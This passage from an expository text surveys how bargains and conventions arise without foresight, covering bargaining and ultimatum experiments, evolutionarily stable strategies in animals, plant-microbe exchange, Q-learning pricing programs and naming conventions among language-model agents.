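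The training still influenced which of these equilibria a group reached. The median claim in the first role ended between 6.35 and 7.20 in groups trained on equal gains, and between 8.00 and 8.55 in groups trained on the Nash solution. Claims had stopped changing by about the last ten games, so unfinished adjustment alone doesn't explain the gap. Theory predicted the range of possible outcomes quite well, but which one a group reached depended on its history. Forty games are far too few to test Young's prediction about which convention would last longest.

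Binmore and colleagues admit that their marker encouraged students to respond to past claims, so they trained five more groups on equal gains without it. These groups moved away from equality too. The students still had plenty of help, because they could see their partners' last claims and which of them would conflict with a new one. In computer simulations of people who made only best replies, claims moved much more slowly than in the real groups. Binmore and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety in real people's claims, which the simulations lacked.

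Bargainers in other experiments are not always so willing to abandon equality. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call it a recurring puzzle that bargainers exploit a strong position less than theory predicts, and connect this with a norm of splitting 50–50. The Michigan students were dividing an irregular surplus with no obvious half. The Texas students were dividing a dollar, and they split it evenly until the guaranteed 30 cents made that unprofitable.

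### Why learning can stop at a generous offer

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this should offer the smallest amount possible. This is the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. But every other division can also be a Nash equilibrium. If responders refuse anything below 40%, proposers do best to offer 40%, and the responders' policy then costs them nothing.

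In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), Roth and Erev analyse an ultimatum experiment that Roth and others had run in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. People kept the same role for ten rounds and met a different opponent in each. In the first round, proposers' most common demand in every country was 500 tokens out of 1,000. After ten rounds it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel and to 550 or 600 in Japan. In all four countries it stayed far below the 995 or 1,000 that a proposer with foresight would demand.

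Roth and Erev explain this with their model of reinforcement learning. If a proposer demands 900 and the responder refuses, the responder loses 100, but the proposer loses the 500 or so that a moderate demand would probably have brought. Proposers therefore learn to moderate their demands faster than responders learn to accept bad offers. As in the contract example and O'Connor's models, the side that learns faster gives way.

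The researchers started simulated players with the choices that people in each country had made in the first two rounds. In the Israeli simulations, the most common demand typically rose from 500 to 600 by about the fourth round. In the Slovenian simulations, it usually stayed at 500 even after 1,000 rounds. The model did less well for Japan, where the rise seen in the experiment occurred within ten rounds in only about 15% of simulations.

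Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether generous offers could survive in the long run, when people have had time to discover that refusing money is costly. Their simplest version has only two possible offers. The proposer's payoff comes first:

| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| **High offer** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
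| **Low offer** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let y be the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A low offer earns the proposer 3y on average and a high offer earns 2, so low offers earn more only when y is above 2/3. When nearly all proposers make high offers, responders almost never face a low one, so those who would refuse it do as well as those who would accept.

Two weak forces now act on the responders. A few proposers still make low offers by mistake, which rewards responders who accept them. But responders sometimes pick up an unsuitable habit, perhaps by confusing this game with another. If these errors are equally likely to lead responders to accept or reject low offers, they push y towards one half, where low offers earn proposers less than high ones. When errors are rare, high offers can last if responders err at least about 5.8 times as often as proposers.

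Gale and colleagues think responders will be more careless than proposers, because people pay less attention when they have less at stake, and a responder who faces a tiny offer loses almost nothing by rejecting it. They built this into a larger model with 40 units to divide, in which every offer was equally common at first. In all sixteen parameter combinations they tried, proposers ended up offering 9 units, or about 22%.

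The exact figure depends on the pattern of errors, as Gale and colleagues stress. It also depends on the payoffs. If a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, proposers would do better with low offers whenever more than 40% of responders accepted them, so an even split among responders would no longer prevent such offers.

The theory explains why offers need not fall to zero, but not why people offer 40% or 50%. Gale and colleagues attribute these offers to habits from ordinary life, where a person who refuses a bad deal may gain a reputation for toughness or find a better deal elsewhere. In their model, offers that start at half usually fall to about a quarter. Ten rounds are too few to show whether real offers would do the same, but in two of the four countries the typical offer had not fallen.

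### Fairness as a rival explanation

Many researchers give a simpler account of the ultimatum game. They say that people care about fairness and will pay to punish someone who treats them unfairly. This explains why some responders refuse low offers in the first round, before they have learned anything about the game.

Gale and colleagues object that one can explain almost any division by choosing a suitable idea of fairness, and that such explanations do not explain where the idea comes from. They do not deny that a responder who gets a bad offer feels angry, but they think the anger is a learned response that survived because it was useful in other situations. They compare it to leaving a tip in a restaurant one will never visit again.

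The Michigan students provide some evidence that ideas of fairness follow experience. After the last game, Binmore and colleagues asked them what a fair claim would be. Across groups, the median answer rose almost one for one with the median of what members had been claiming, so groups that had learned different divisions regarded different divisions as fair. The link was much weaker for individuals, whose own last claims explained only about 14% of the variation in their answers. About 35% of the students said people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, while the rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had.

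Results from a market game are also evidence against a simple taste for equality. In the same four countries, nine buyers made offers for one object, and the seller could accept the highest. By the tenth round, between 40% and just over 70% of offers were at the highest possible price, which left the buyers with almost nothing. A defender of the fairness theory could reply that a single buyer cannot make the outcome fairer by offering less, because another buyer will win, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game can always deprive a greedy proposer of the money.

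In *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Abbink, Bolton and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They found patterns consistent with punishment that learning alone cannot explain. People's first choices differed systematically between versions of the game, and these differences carried over into later play. A Japanese replication, *最終提案ゲームにおける適応的学習と懲罰* ("Adaptive learning and punishment in the ultimatum game"), broadly supported their results, with some differences.

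The two explanations are therefore partly compatible. Roth and Erev's model takes people's first choices as given and predicts how they will change. If those choices reflect a wish to punish unfairness, learning may preserve the effects of that wish for a long time, especially in a game with so many equilibria. But in that case the model alone cannot explain why the bargain is generous.

### What changes when people know the other side's payoffs

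Someone who predicts other people's choices needs to know their payoffs, but someone who adjusts blindly has no use for that information. Experimenters can therefore learn something about how people decide by withholding it.

Roth and Erev compare two such treatments of the "best-shot" game. Two players choose in turn how many units of a shared good to provide, and both benefit from whichever quantity is larger. The first unit is worth $1 to each player, and every further unit is worth five cents less than the one before. Each unit costs its provider 82 cents. If the first player provides nothing, the second earns the most, 42 cents, by providing four units, and the first gets $3.70. A first player who knows the second player's payoffs can work this out and provide nothing, while one who doesn't know them has to find out by trying.

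Both groups played ten rounds, with a new opponent each time. Among those who knew that the payoffs were the same for both players, every first player had stopped contributing before the tenth round. Those who knew only their own payoffs moved in the same direction more slowly. By the tenth round, the most common outcome in both groups was the one predicted for players with foresight.

Roth and Erev's simulated players, who use no information about anyone else's payoffs, reproduced this difference when they began with the choices each group had made in the first two rounds. After ten simulated rounds, first players provided nothing about 80% of the time in the informed condition and just over 50% of the time in the uninformed one. Knowledge of the other side's payoffs seems to have affected mainly people's initial choices. The informed players may have been predicting their opponents at the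 start, but after that both groups could have been learning in the same way.

Roth and Erev call this conclusion speculative, since it rests on a few games. A good fit also doesn't prove that people learn by reinforcement, because someone who expects opponents to behave as they did before might make much the same choices.

Experiments on tacit bargaining also suggest that people reason differently when they know what is at stake for the other side. According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, the labels and other cues that create Schelling's focal points do little to help people coordinate when their interests conflict and they know the exact payoffs. The cues help more when people don't know the exact payoffs, though still less than when their interests don't conflict.

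Even in the Hawk–Dove experiment, where students knew least about whom they were facing, they seem to have done more than adjust blindly. At the start of each two-population period, the share of hawks jumped to two thirds or more before the two sides began to separate. Oprea and colleagues suspect a short-lived feud in which neither side wanted to be the doves. The jump was largest in the later periods, when the students had already seen several times how such contests ended.

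## Do animals and simple learning programs reach bargains?

Students in a laboratory can reason about their opponents even when the experimenters tell them little. A spider or a bacterium presumably cannot, and a simple pricing program does only the arithmetic its designer gave it. If parties like these settle on stable terms, their own foresight cannot be the reason.

### Strategies that resist newcomers

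In 1973 Maynard Smith and Price tried to explain why animals of the same species usually settle disputes by displays and pushing contests instead of dangerous fights. They wanted an explanation based on what individuals gain, whereas many biologists thought animals held back for the good of the species. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace the idea to a 1968 manuscript on antlers by Price, who knew Cold War theories of deterrence well. The strategy that did best in the 1973 article was "retaliator", which fights dangerously only if the opponent does so first.

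The article introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare newcomer can displace once everyone uses it. Let E(I, J) be the payoff to strategy I against strategy J, measured in expected offspring. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare newcomer meets almost only users of I, so it fails if it does worse against them than they do against each other. If it does equally well, its numbers may drift upwards by chance until newcomers start to meet one another. The second condition ensures that I then does better than the newcomer. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when both sides play it, but some Nash equilibria fail the second condition. The animals need not know any of this because, as Maynard Smith (1989) put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*,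 "natural selection replaces reason".

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, which the students in the previous section played with different payoffs. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed it for animals. Hawks fight until one is injured or retreats. Doves only display, and retreat if attacked. When two doves meet, each wins half the time. If winning adds 6 to an animal's payoff and injury subtracts 10, two hawks average (6 − 10)/2 = −2 each.

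| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 6 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 3 |

Hawks earn more than doves when hawks are rare but less when they are common. When 60% of contestants act as hawks, both actions earn 1.2 on average. In general, the share of hawks at which the two actions earn the same is the value of winning divided by the cost of injury. The mixture also passes the second condition, because it does better against hawks than hawks do (−1.2 rather than −2) and better against doves than doves do (4.8 rather than 3).

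If the benefit of winning outweighs the harm from an injury, every animal fights. New honeybee queens fight to the death, because at most one of them can inherit the colony and the loser has no other chance to reproduce. Leimar and McNamara conclude that the threat of retaliation matters less than Maynard Smith and Price thought. Animals fight dangerously when losing would leave them little chance to reproduce later.

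### Does an owner win because it is the owner?

Maynard Smith and Parker showed that animals can avoid most of the damage by using a difference between them that is unrelated to strength. Suppose the contestant that arrives first is the owner, and each animal is the owner half the time. Under what biologists call the *bourgeois* strategy, an animal acts as a hawk when it is the owner and as a dove when it is the intruder. Two such animals never fight and average 3 each, compared with 1.2 in the mixture. Among bourgeois animals, one that always acts as a hawk gets 6 as owner and −2 as intruder, an average of 2. One that always acts as a dove averages 1.5, so neither can spread.

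The opposite rule, under which intruders win and owners leave, is just as stable on these payoffs. But *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that it is almost nonexistent in nature, which suggests that real contests are not symmetrical. Maynard Smith and Parker partly explained this by showing that if owners have more to gain, a population that starts out ignoring ownership will evolve towards letting owners win, though the opposite rule could persist once established. More recent models have made it harder to treat ownership as a pure convention. In *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022), simulated networks tended towards norms against ownership. Ownership became predominant when the stakes were high, but in those cases it was no longer conventional.

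The most famous field evidence comes from the speckled wood butterfly, which the zoologist Nick Davies studied in a wood near Oxford in the summer of 1976. Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the experiment in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Male butterflies waited for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When another male arrived, the two spiralled upwards for a few seconds and the intruder left. Davies caught an owner, waited for a newcomer to settle, and then released the first male. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes and the first male had held the patch for hours. Males that Davies released onto an empty patch quickly took it back, so being caught had not made them give up territories altogether.

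Later work did not support the view that this was an arbitrary convention. Leimar and McNamara cite field observations in which owners that left voluntarily usually won their patch back when they returned. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, experimented on two populations and ruled out both an arbitrary rule and the idea that the warmer male wins. Their results suggest that more aggressive males accumulate as owners, and that winning makes them more likely to win again. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* similarly found that, among butterflies with no previous contests, more active males were more likely to win.

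The sunny patches are worth having. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found that residents mated about twice as often as other males in an enclosure with one patch. That does not show that the patch was worth more to the owner than to the intruder, as a rival explanation to the convention would require. The coloured spots that Davies put on the butterflies' wings with felt-tip pens may also have affected the contests, and Davies later regretted not checking. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* cites an experiment in which males with a red spot beat males with a green one more often than not, and suggests that rivals broke off the chase sooner when they saw red.

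Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to accept the arbitrary convention as the explanation. He now thinks that patches were so plentiful that summer that an intruder did better to wait for the next one than to fight. In his 1989 essay, Maynard Smith had replied to sceptics that ownership would settle contests even if owners had no more to gain than intruders. This defends the theory, but it also means that seeing owners win is not enough to confirm it.

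A South American spider is a better case, though not a conclusive one. For *Bourgeois Behavior and Freeloading in the Colonial Orb Web Spider Parawixia bistriata* (2013), Wenseleers, Bacon and colleagues watched colonies in Brazil. In each colony, hundreds of spiders leave a shared shelter at sunset and build separate webs on common scaffolding. A spider that has started a web bounces on the line when another approaches. In 189 of 203 encounters the intruder left, and none of the 203 led to a serious fight or a takeover. Owners weighed 554 mg on average and webless spiders 494 mg, but the samples were so small that chance could explain the difference.

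To show that ownership itself decides who wins, researchers would have to swap an owner and an intruder and see whether the new owner wins, but this would wreck the webs. Owners may instead win because stronger spiders get to the good places first. Members of a colony are probably siblings, which gives them another reason not to hurt each other.

Once the webs were finished and the space had run out, however, only 38 of 90 webless spiders left when the owner bounced. The rest waited at the edge for large prey. In 11 of 19 trials, at least one webless spider got food from an insect the researchers had put in a nearby web, usually by sharing it with the owner. An intruder thus leaves if it can easily find another site and otherwise stays for a share. This resembles a bargain whose terms depend on outside options, but each spider only has to respond to how crowded the scaffolding is.

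### The streetcar that stops at Nash equilibrium

These arguments assume that selection favours whichever strategy produces more offspring. In sexual species, this assumption can fail because of how genes are inherited. If an animal does well because it carries particular versions of two genes, its offspring may inherit one without the other, so the successful combination keeps breaking up. In the 1960s the geneticist P. A. P. Moran found examples with two genes in which the average success of a population falls until it reaches a resting point. Some theorists concluded that they could no longer assume selection leads to well-adapted behaviour.

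Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein answered this at the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. They compared a population to a streetcar. While its set of genes is fixed, the population comes to rest at a stop where its behaviour may be far from the best available. When a mutation appears that can spread, the streetcar moves on. It reaches the terminus only when no possible mutation can change how often the population takes each action.

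Hammerstein and Selten proved two theorems about a standard model with two genes. First, only a Nash equilibrium can be a terminus. Second, if every member of the population uses the same strategy, the population is at a terminus exactly when that strategy is evolutionarily stable. The theorems give Nash's mass-action argument a genetic foundation, in which mutation introduces the actions that nobody is using yet.

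The theorems also have the same gap as Nash's argument. Natural selection leads to an equilibrium only "if it converges at all", and the theorems do not limit how long a population may stay in an intermediate state on the way. They also do not determine which equilibrium it reaches, so a population could end up with either owners or intruders winning.

A population of side-blotched lizards in California is the best-known candidate for one that never settles into equilibrium. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males sneak into orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. Each colour therefore gains when the colour it beats is common, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the frequencies of the three colours rise and fall.

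Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, estimated the payoffs by fitting the replicator dynamics to about 25 years of counts from a natural population and 14 years from three populations in which they had set the starting mix. They confirmed the circle of best replies, but also found that each colour does worst when it is common, which pulls the population back towards a fixed mixture. That mixture is an evolutionarily stable Nash equilibrium, and the observed cycles of four to five years surround it. Weather seems to keep pushing the population away from this equilibrium, and over about ten generations it brought the cycles of the four populations into step. The lizards are therefore weaker evidence against equilibrium than people usually assume. Nash's average frequencies would describe them fairly well over a few decades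 but poorly in any one year.

These estimates are based on the assumption that three versions of one gene produce the colours, which now looks wrong. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two versions of the relevant stretch of DNA. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of the first version. Of the 45 blue males, 42 had at least one copy of the second, as did 16 of the 20 yellow males. Corl and colleagues infer that males with the second version turn yellow and sneak if they fail to get a territory, and turn blue and guard mates if they get one. Observers had already seen yellow males turn blue late in the season when a territory became free.

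If this is right, blue and yellow are two parts of one conditional rule, much like the bourgeois strategy. Corl and colleagues also found in simulations that such a rule makes it easier for all three colours to survive. Someone would have to re-estimate the payoffs on this basis to find out whether the attracting mixture remains.

European wall lizards show that a long-lasting equilibrium can end. They too had three colours, which had coexisted for about a million years. Uller (2026), in *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism*, reports that a new form with a white throat upset the balance. A biologist who had observed the three colours before that would have had good reason to think the equilibrium was permanent.

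### Trade between plants and microbes

Exchange between species resembles a contract more than a fight over territory does. Peas, soybeans and other legumes house rhizobia, a group of bacteria, in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Both gain, but each would grow faster if it got more and gave less.

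In 2007, Erol Akçay and Joan Roughgarden modelled this exchange as a negotiation. They calculated how fast the plant and a nodule would grow at different rates of exchange, based on the metabolism of each, and used these growth rates as the payoffs. They compared the process to wage talks between a firm and a trade union, in which either side can interrupt the exchange. In their model, the exchange settles at the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two payoffs.

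A theory of wage bargaining by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, older than Nash's, helps to explain why disputes of this kind can lead to the Nash solution. Harsanyi recalled at the Nobel seminar that his first paper on game theory had proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. Suppose the present exchange is worth 6 to the plant and 2 to the nodule, and that other terms would be worth 5 and 3. The nodule would accept a risk of up to 1/3 that the exchange ends for good to get the new terms, since a two-thirds chance of 3 is worth 2. The plant would accept a risk of only 1/6 to keep the old ones. If the party that will accept less risk gives way, the plant concedes, and the product of the payoffs rises from 12 to 15. Every concession under this rule raises the product, so concessions stop at the Nash solution.

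Young's landlords and tenants reach the same division over many generations of bargainers, while the plant and the nodule would have to reach it within one growing season. They could do so only if evolution had given them chemical responses that act like the concession rule.

Experiments show that plants and microbes respond to what they receive. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around soybean nodules with a mixture containing almost no nitrogen, so that normal rhizobia could not supply any. The rhizobia produced about half as many descendants, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen. In 2011 another team led by Kiers found that plants supplied more carbon to the root fungi that provided more phosphorus. The fungi also provided more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon, so neither side simply controlled the other.

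The exchange is not always so even. In 2012 Florian Walder and colleagues grew flax and sorghum together on a shared network of fungi. Sorghum supplied most of the carbon, but flax, which supplied little, received most of the nitrogen and phosphorus the fungi delivered. We would not expect this if the best supplier got the most in return, although it might happen in a market where the two plants value carbon very differently.

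These findings justify calling the exchange conditional, but calling it a bargain is a more specific claim. A plant that sends carbon to whichever roots are growing fastest would also appear to reward good partners, without any negotiation. The bargaining model adds something if it correctly predicts the terms of exchange. Testing its main prediction would require measuring how fast both parties grow at several rates of exchange and checking whether the actual rate maximises the product of their growth rates. The experiments by Kiers and colleagues compared better partners with worse ones, so they did not test this prediction.

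The model makes another prediction that could distinguish it from simple rewards. Akçay and Ellen Simms found in 2011 that when several nodules negotiate with one plant, the plant gives more to the cooperative ones only if they also improve its alternatives when it negotiates with the rest. A plant with two strains of bacteria sometimes does worse than it would with either strain alone. They also found that rewards within each plant are not enough to keep cooperative strains common in the wider population. Selection may therefore gradually replace one party with a less generous partner, even if the negotiation works well for both.

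### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Learning programs allow a stricter test, because researchers can read every rule and repeat every history. Much of this work uses *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. The entry estimates how much the program will earn in total, counting later rounds for slightly less, if it takes that action now. After each round the program updates one entry:

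new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × best entry in the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on the next round. Suppose the entry for charging 8, after both sellers charged 8 last time, is 60. The program charges 8 again, earns 4, and reaches a situation where its best entry is 62. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the entry becomes about 60.4. The program usually chooses the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries one at random, less and less often over time.

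In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues let two simple learning programs compete as sellers. Each program had access only to the prices from the previous round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

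The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next round, and over several rounds both returned to the old level. In most runs the forced cut did not pay. The folk theorem describes this pattern, in which the expectation of a price war keeps both prices high. Neither program has a model of its rival, but the table entries reflect the profits that followed earlier price cuts, and therefore how the rival tends to react. A Q-learner that remembers past prices thus gains some of the benefits of foresight from experience alone.

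Other researchers suspected that high prices often reflect a failure to learn. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found in 2008 that Q-learning firms restricted their output even when they could not punish each other. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate of the value of the action it has just taken. If a low price happens to earn little early on, while the rival is still experimenting, the program may never try that price again. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this by having programs also calculate what every other price would have earned in the same round. Prices then fell close to the competitive level.

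Nash assumed that participants learn what their unused actions would earn. The programs that learned this behaved roughly as he predicted for a single round, while the others kept prices up.

Theoretical work from 2025 shows that both explanations are possible, as is a third. Quentin Bertrand, Juan Duque, Calvano and colleagues studied a Q-learning program that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against itself. They proved that under broad conditions it moves from constant defection to a strategy called *Pavlov*, which responds to the other player as tat for tit does. After one player defects, both defect once and then cooperate again.

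Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting leaves the player worse off if the next round counts for more than half as much as this one. The program has therefore learned a strategy that would deter even an opponent who calculated.

Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues proved that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes. In their setting, one seller uses any program that learns without regret, as defined earlier, and a second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it. Prices end up far above the competitive level even if the second seller cannot react to the first.

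Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price to about zero. But if the second seller picks a price at random between 0 and 1, a first seller that charges p makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. A learning program in the first seller's position learns that this is highest at p = 1/2, where it earns 0.25. The second seller then earns 0.125 on average, so both earn more than they would under ordinary competition. The program has learned correctly, and neither seller has threatened the other.

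High prices alone therefore cannot show that two programs have reached a bargain. Researchers have to force a deviation and see whether it is profitable, as Calvano and colleagues did, and check whether each program is making the best reply to the other's rule. By that standard, some pairs of programs do reach a bargain that nobody planned. But they need a very long time in a stable market, and whether they succeed depends on details of their design, such as what they remember and which results they record.

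### Conventions among language models

Programs built on large language models adapt much faster. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli reported on groups of language-model agents that played a naming game like the one Centola and Baronchelli had given to people. The agents chose from a short list of names and saw only their own recent rounds, but whole groups soon came to use the same name.

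Groups also settled on some names much more often than others, even where a single agent with no history showed no preference between them. This bias came from the interaction, so testing the agents individually would not have revealed it. As in the experiments with people, a committed minority could switch a group to a new name, but the size of the minority needed varied widely between models.

This is a doubtful example of learning without foresight. The models had trained on huge amounts of human writing, which is full of conventions and of people reasoning about what others will do, and the researchers' instructions explained the game and its rewards. The agents may therefore have drawn on human foresight as well as on what had just worked. They also had nothing to bargain over, since every name was worth the same to both sides.
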